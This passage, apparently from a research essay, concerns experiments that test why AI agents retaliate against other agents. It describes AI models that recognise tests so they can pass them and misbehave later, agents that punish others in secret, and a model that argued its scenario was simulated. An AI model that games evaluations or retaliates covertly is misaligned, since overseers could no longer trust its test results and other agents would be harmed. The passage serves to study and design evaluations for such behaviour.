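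Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that thinks its AI has a 50 per cent chance of being misaligned. If a misaligned AI misbehaved at random in 1 per cent of tasks, passing 1,000 tests would reduce that chance to less than 1 in 20,000. But an AI that recognises tests can pass all of them and misbehave later.

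In a study of retaliation, an agent could also be more likely to suspect a test in one condition than in another. "The target will never find out" sounds like the start of a temptation test. If the agent holds back because of that sentence, it will punish less when punishment is hidden and look more strategic than it is. The experimenter should therefore ask the agent in every condition what it thinks the exercise is for, using branches that split off after the decision. It also helps to tell the agent just as prominently in the open condition that the target will find out.

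Believing that the target is imaginary could have the opposite effect, because an agent may punish more freely if it thinks nobody will lose anything. This belief is separate from suspecting a test. In 89 per cent of runs of the simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident for similar reasons.

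An agent may be less suspicious of a replayed real task than of a game. The experimenter can take the record of an ordinary task in which another agent used up shared resources, stop it just before the tested agent responds, and change one fact, such as whether the other agent will see what happens next. Retaliation is still evidence even if the agent says it is in a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in general this way. Restraint is much weaker evidence if the agent has recognised that it is being tested.

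An agent's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motive, because a model can produce bad arguments that all support what it was already doing. Mythos 5 did this when it argued that the maintainer was simulated.

### One policy, many copies

The hardest objection to answer is that the 18 points in the invented example are not intrinsic, even if every result is correct. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once with the same policy, meaning the same way of turning situations into actions. Other agents can learn that policy by dealing with other copies, reading published tests or running a copy themselves, so they can foresee a punishment that they will never observe.

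Suppose that other agents have 100 chances to take 23 units from copies of this model, and that any punishment will be secret. If the copies never retaliate, the others can take 2,300 units in all. If the copies retaliate at least three times out of four, removing 31 units each time, taking leads to an average loss (23 − 0.75 × 31 = −0.25 units at three times out of four). Agents that know this policy and care about units will leave the copies alone, so the copies will have nobody to punish and pay no fees. A policy of secret retaliation can therefore protect the copies, even though each act of retaliation costs 9 units and influences nobody.

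The argument resembles the theory that anger works as a commitment. But copies of a model are more alike than any two people, and an agent could adopt the policy after calmly working out what it would achieve. Kovařík and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which one copy of an AI takes a test and another goes to work if the first passes. A copy that can't tell which situation it is in has to choose the same action for both. Similarly, an agent that can't tell secret encounters from public ones might retaliate in both because of what retaliation achieves in public.

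An AI agent's retaliation is strategic if the agent punishes because it believes its policy will influence others. Retaliation that training favoured because it deterred others can still be intrinsic, like anger that evolved as a deterrent.

The basic comparisons can't settle this. Someone who accepts the objection expects punishment even when it is hidden and one-shot, because the policy applies there too. They also expect little punishment when a computer made the choice, because punishing a target that made no choice wouldn't deter anyone. More runs would only measure the same 18 points more precisely.

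Changing what the target could foresee is more informative. In one version, before taking the units, the target knew which model it was dealing with and how that model usually responds. In another, it did not know that anyone could remove units from its reserve, so no policy of punishing could have deterred it. If hidden punishment of the target's choice falls from 30 to 15 per cent in the second version, much of the 18 points depended on the target being able to foresee the punishment.

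The experimenter can also vary whether other copies of the agent will face similar situations. If none will, the agent has no policy across copies to protect by retaliating. This condition is harder to set up without deceiving the agent. The experimenter could train a special version of the model and delete it afterwards, but closely related models would still be in use, and the agent might reason that they will act as it does.

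Both comparisons can support the objection more easily than they can refute it. If punishment stays at 30 per cent, a defender of the objection can reply that a policy without exceptions is easier for others to predict, or that the agent doubted what it was told. Defenders should therefore say in advance which facts ought to weaken the punishment, as with the theory of mistaken habits. If no fact about influence ever changes the punishment, the objection and the intrinsic reading predict the same choices, so no experiment on choices can distinguish them. Such retaliation is intrinsic by the definition used here, whatever purpose the policy serves.

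### Results that would count against each reading

| Reading | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| The agent wants to change the target's behaviour in the game | Punishment stays near 60 per cent when the target won't return and won't find out |
| The agent wants the target to know | Open punishment falls to the hidden rate when the target will shut down straight after reading the notice |
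| The agent retaliates for its own sake | Hidden punishment is as common after the computer's choice as after the target's, or falls to that level when the target couldn't have foreseen it |
| The agent dislikes being behind | After the computer's choice, punishment is as common when the two sides end level as when the target ends ahead |
| The agent is protecting a shared policy | Hidden punishment stays at 30 per cent when the target couldn't have foreseen it and no other copies will face similar situations |
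| The agent is imitating published experiments | The 18-point gap survives new stories and payoffs, and the highest fee the agent will pay depends on what units are worth to its task |

Several of these results depend on showing that two rates are about the same, which takes more data than showing that they differ. With 400 runs per condition and both rates near 30 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.3 points, more than a third of the effect in question. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,800 runs per condition.
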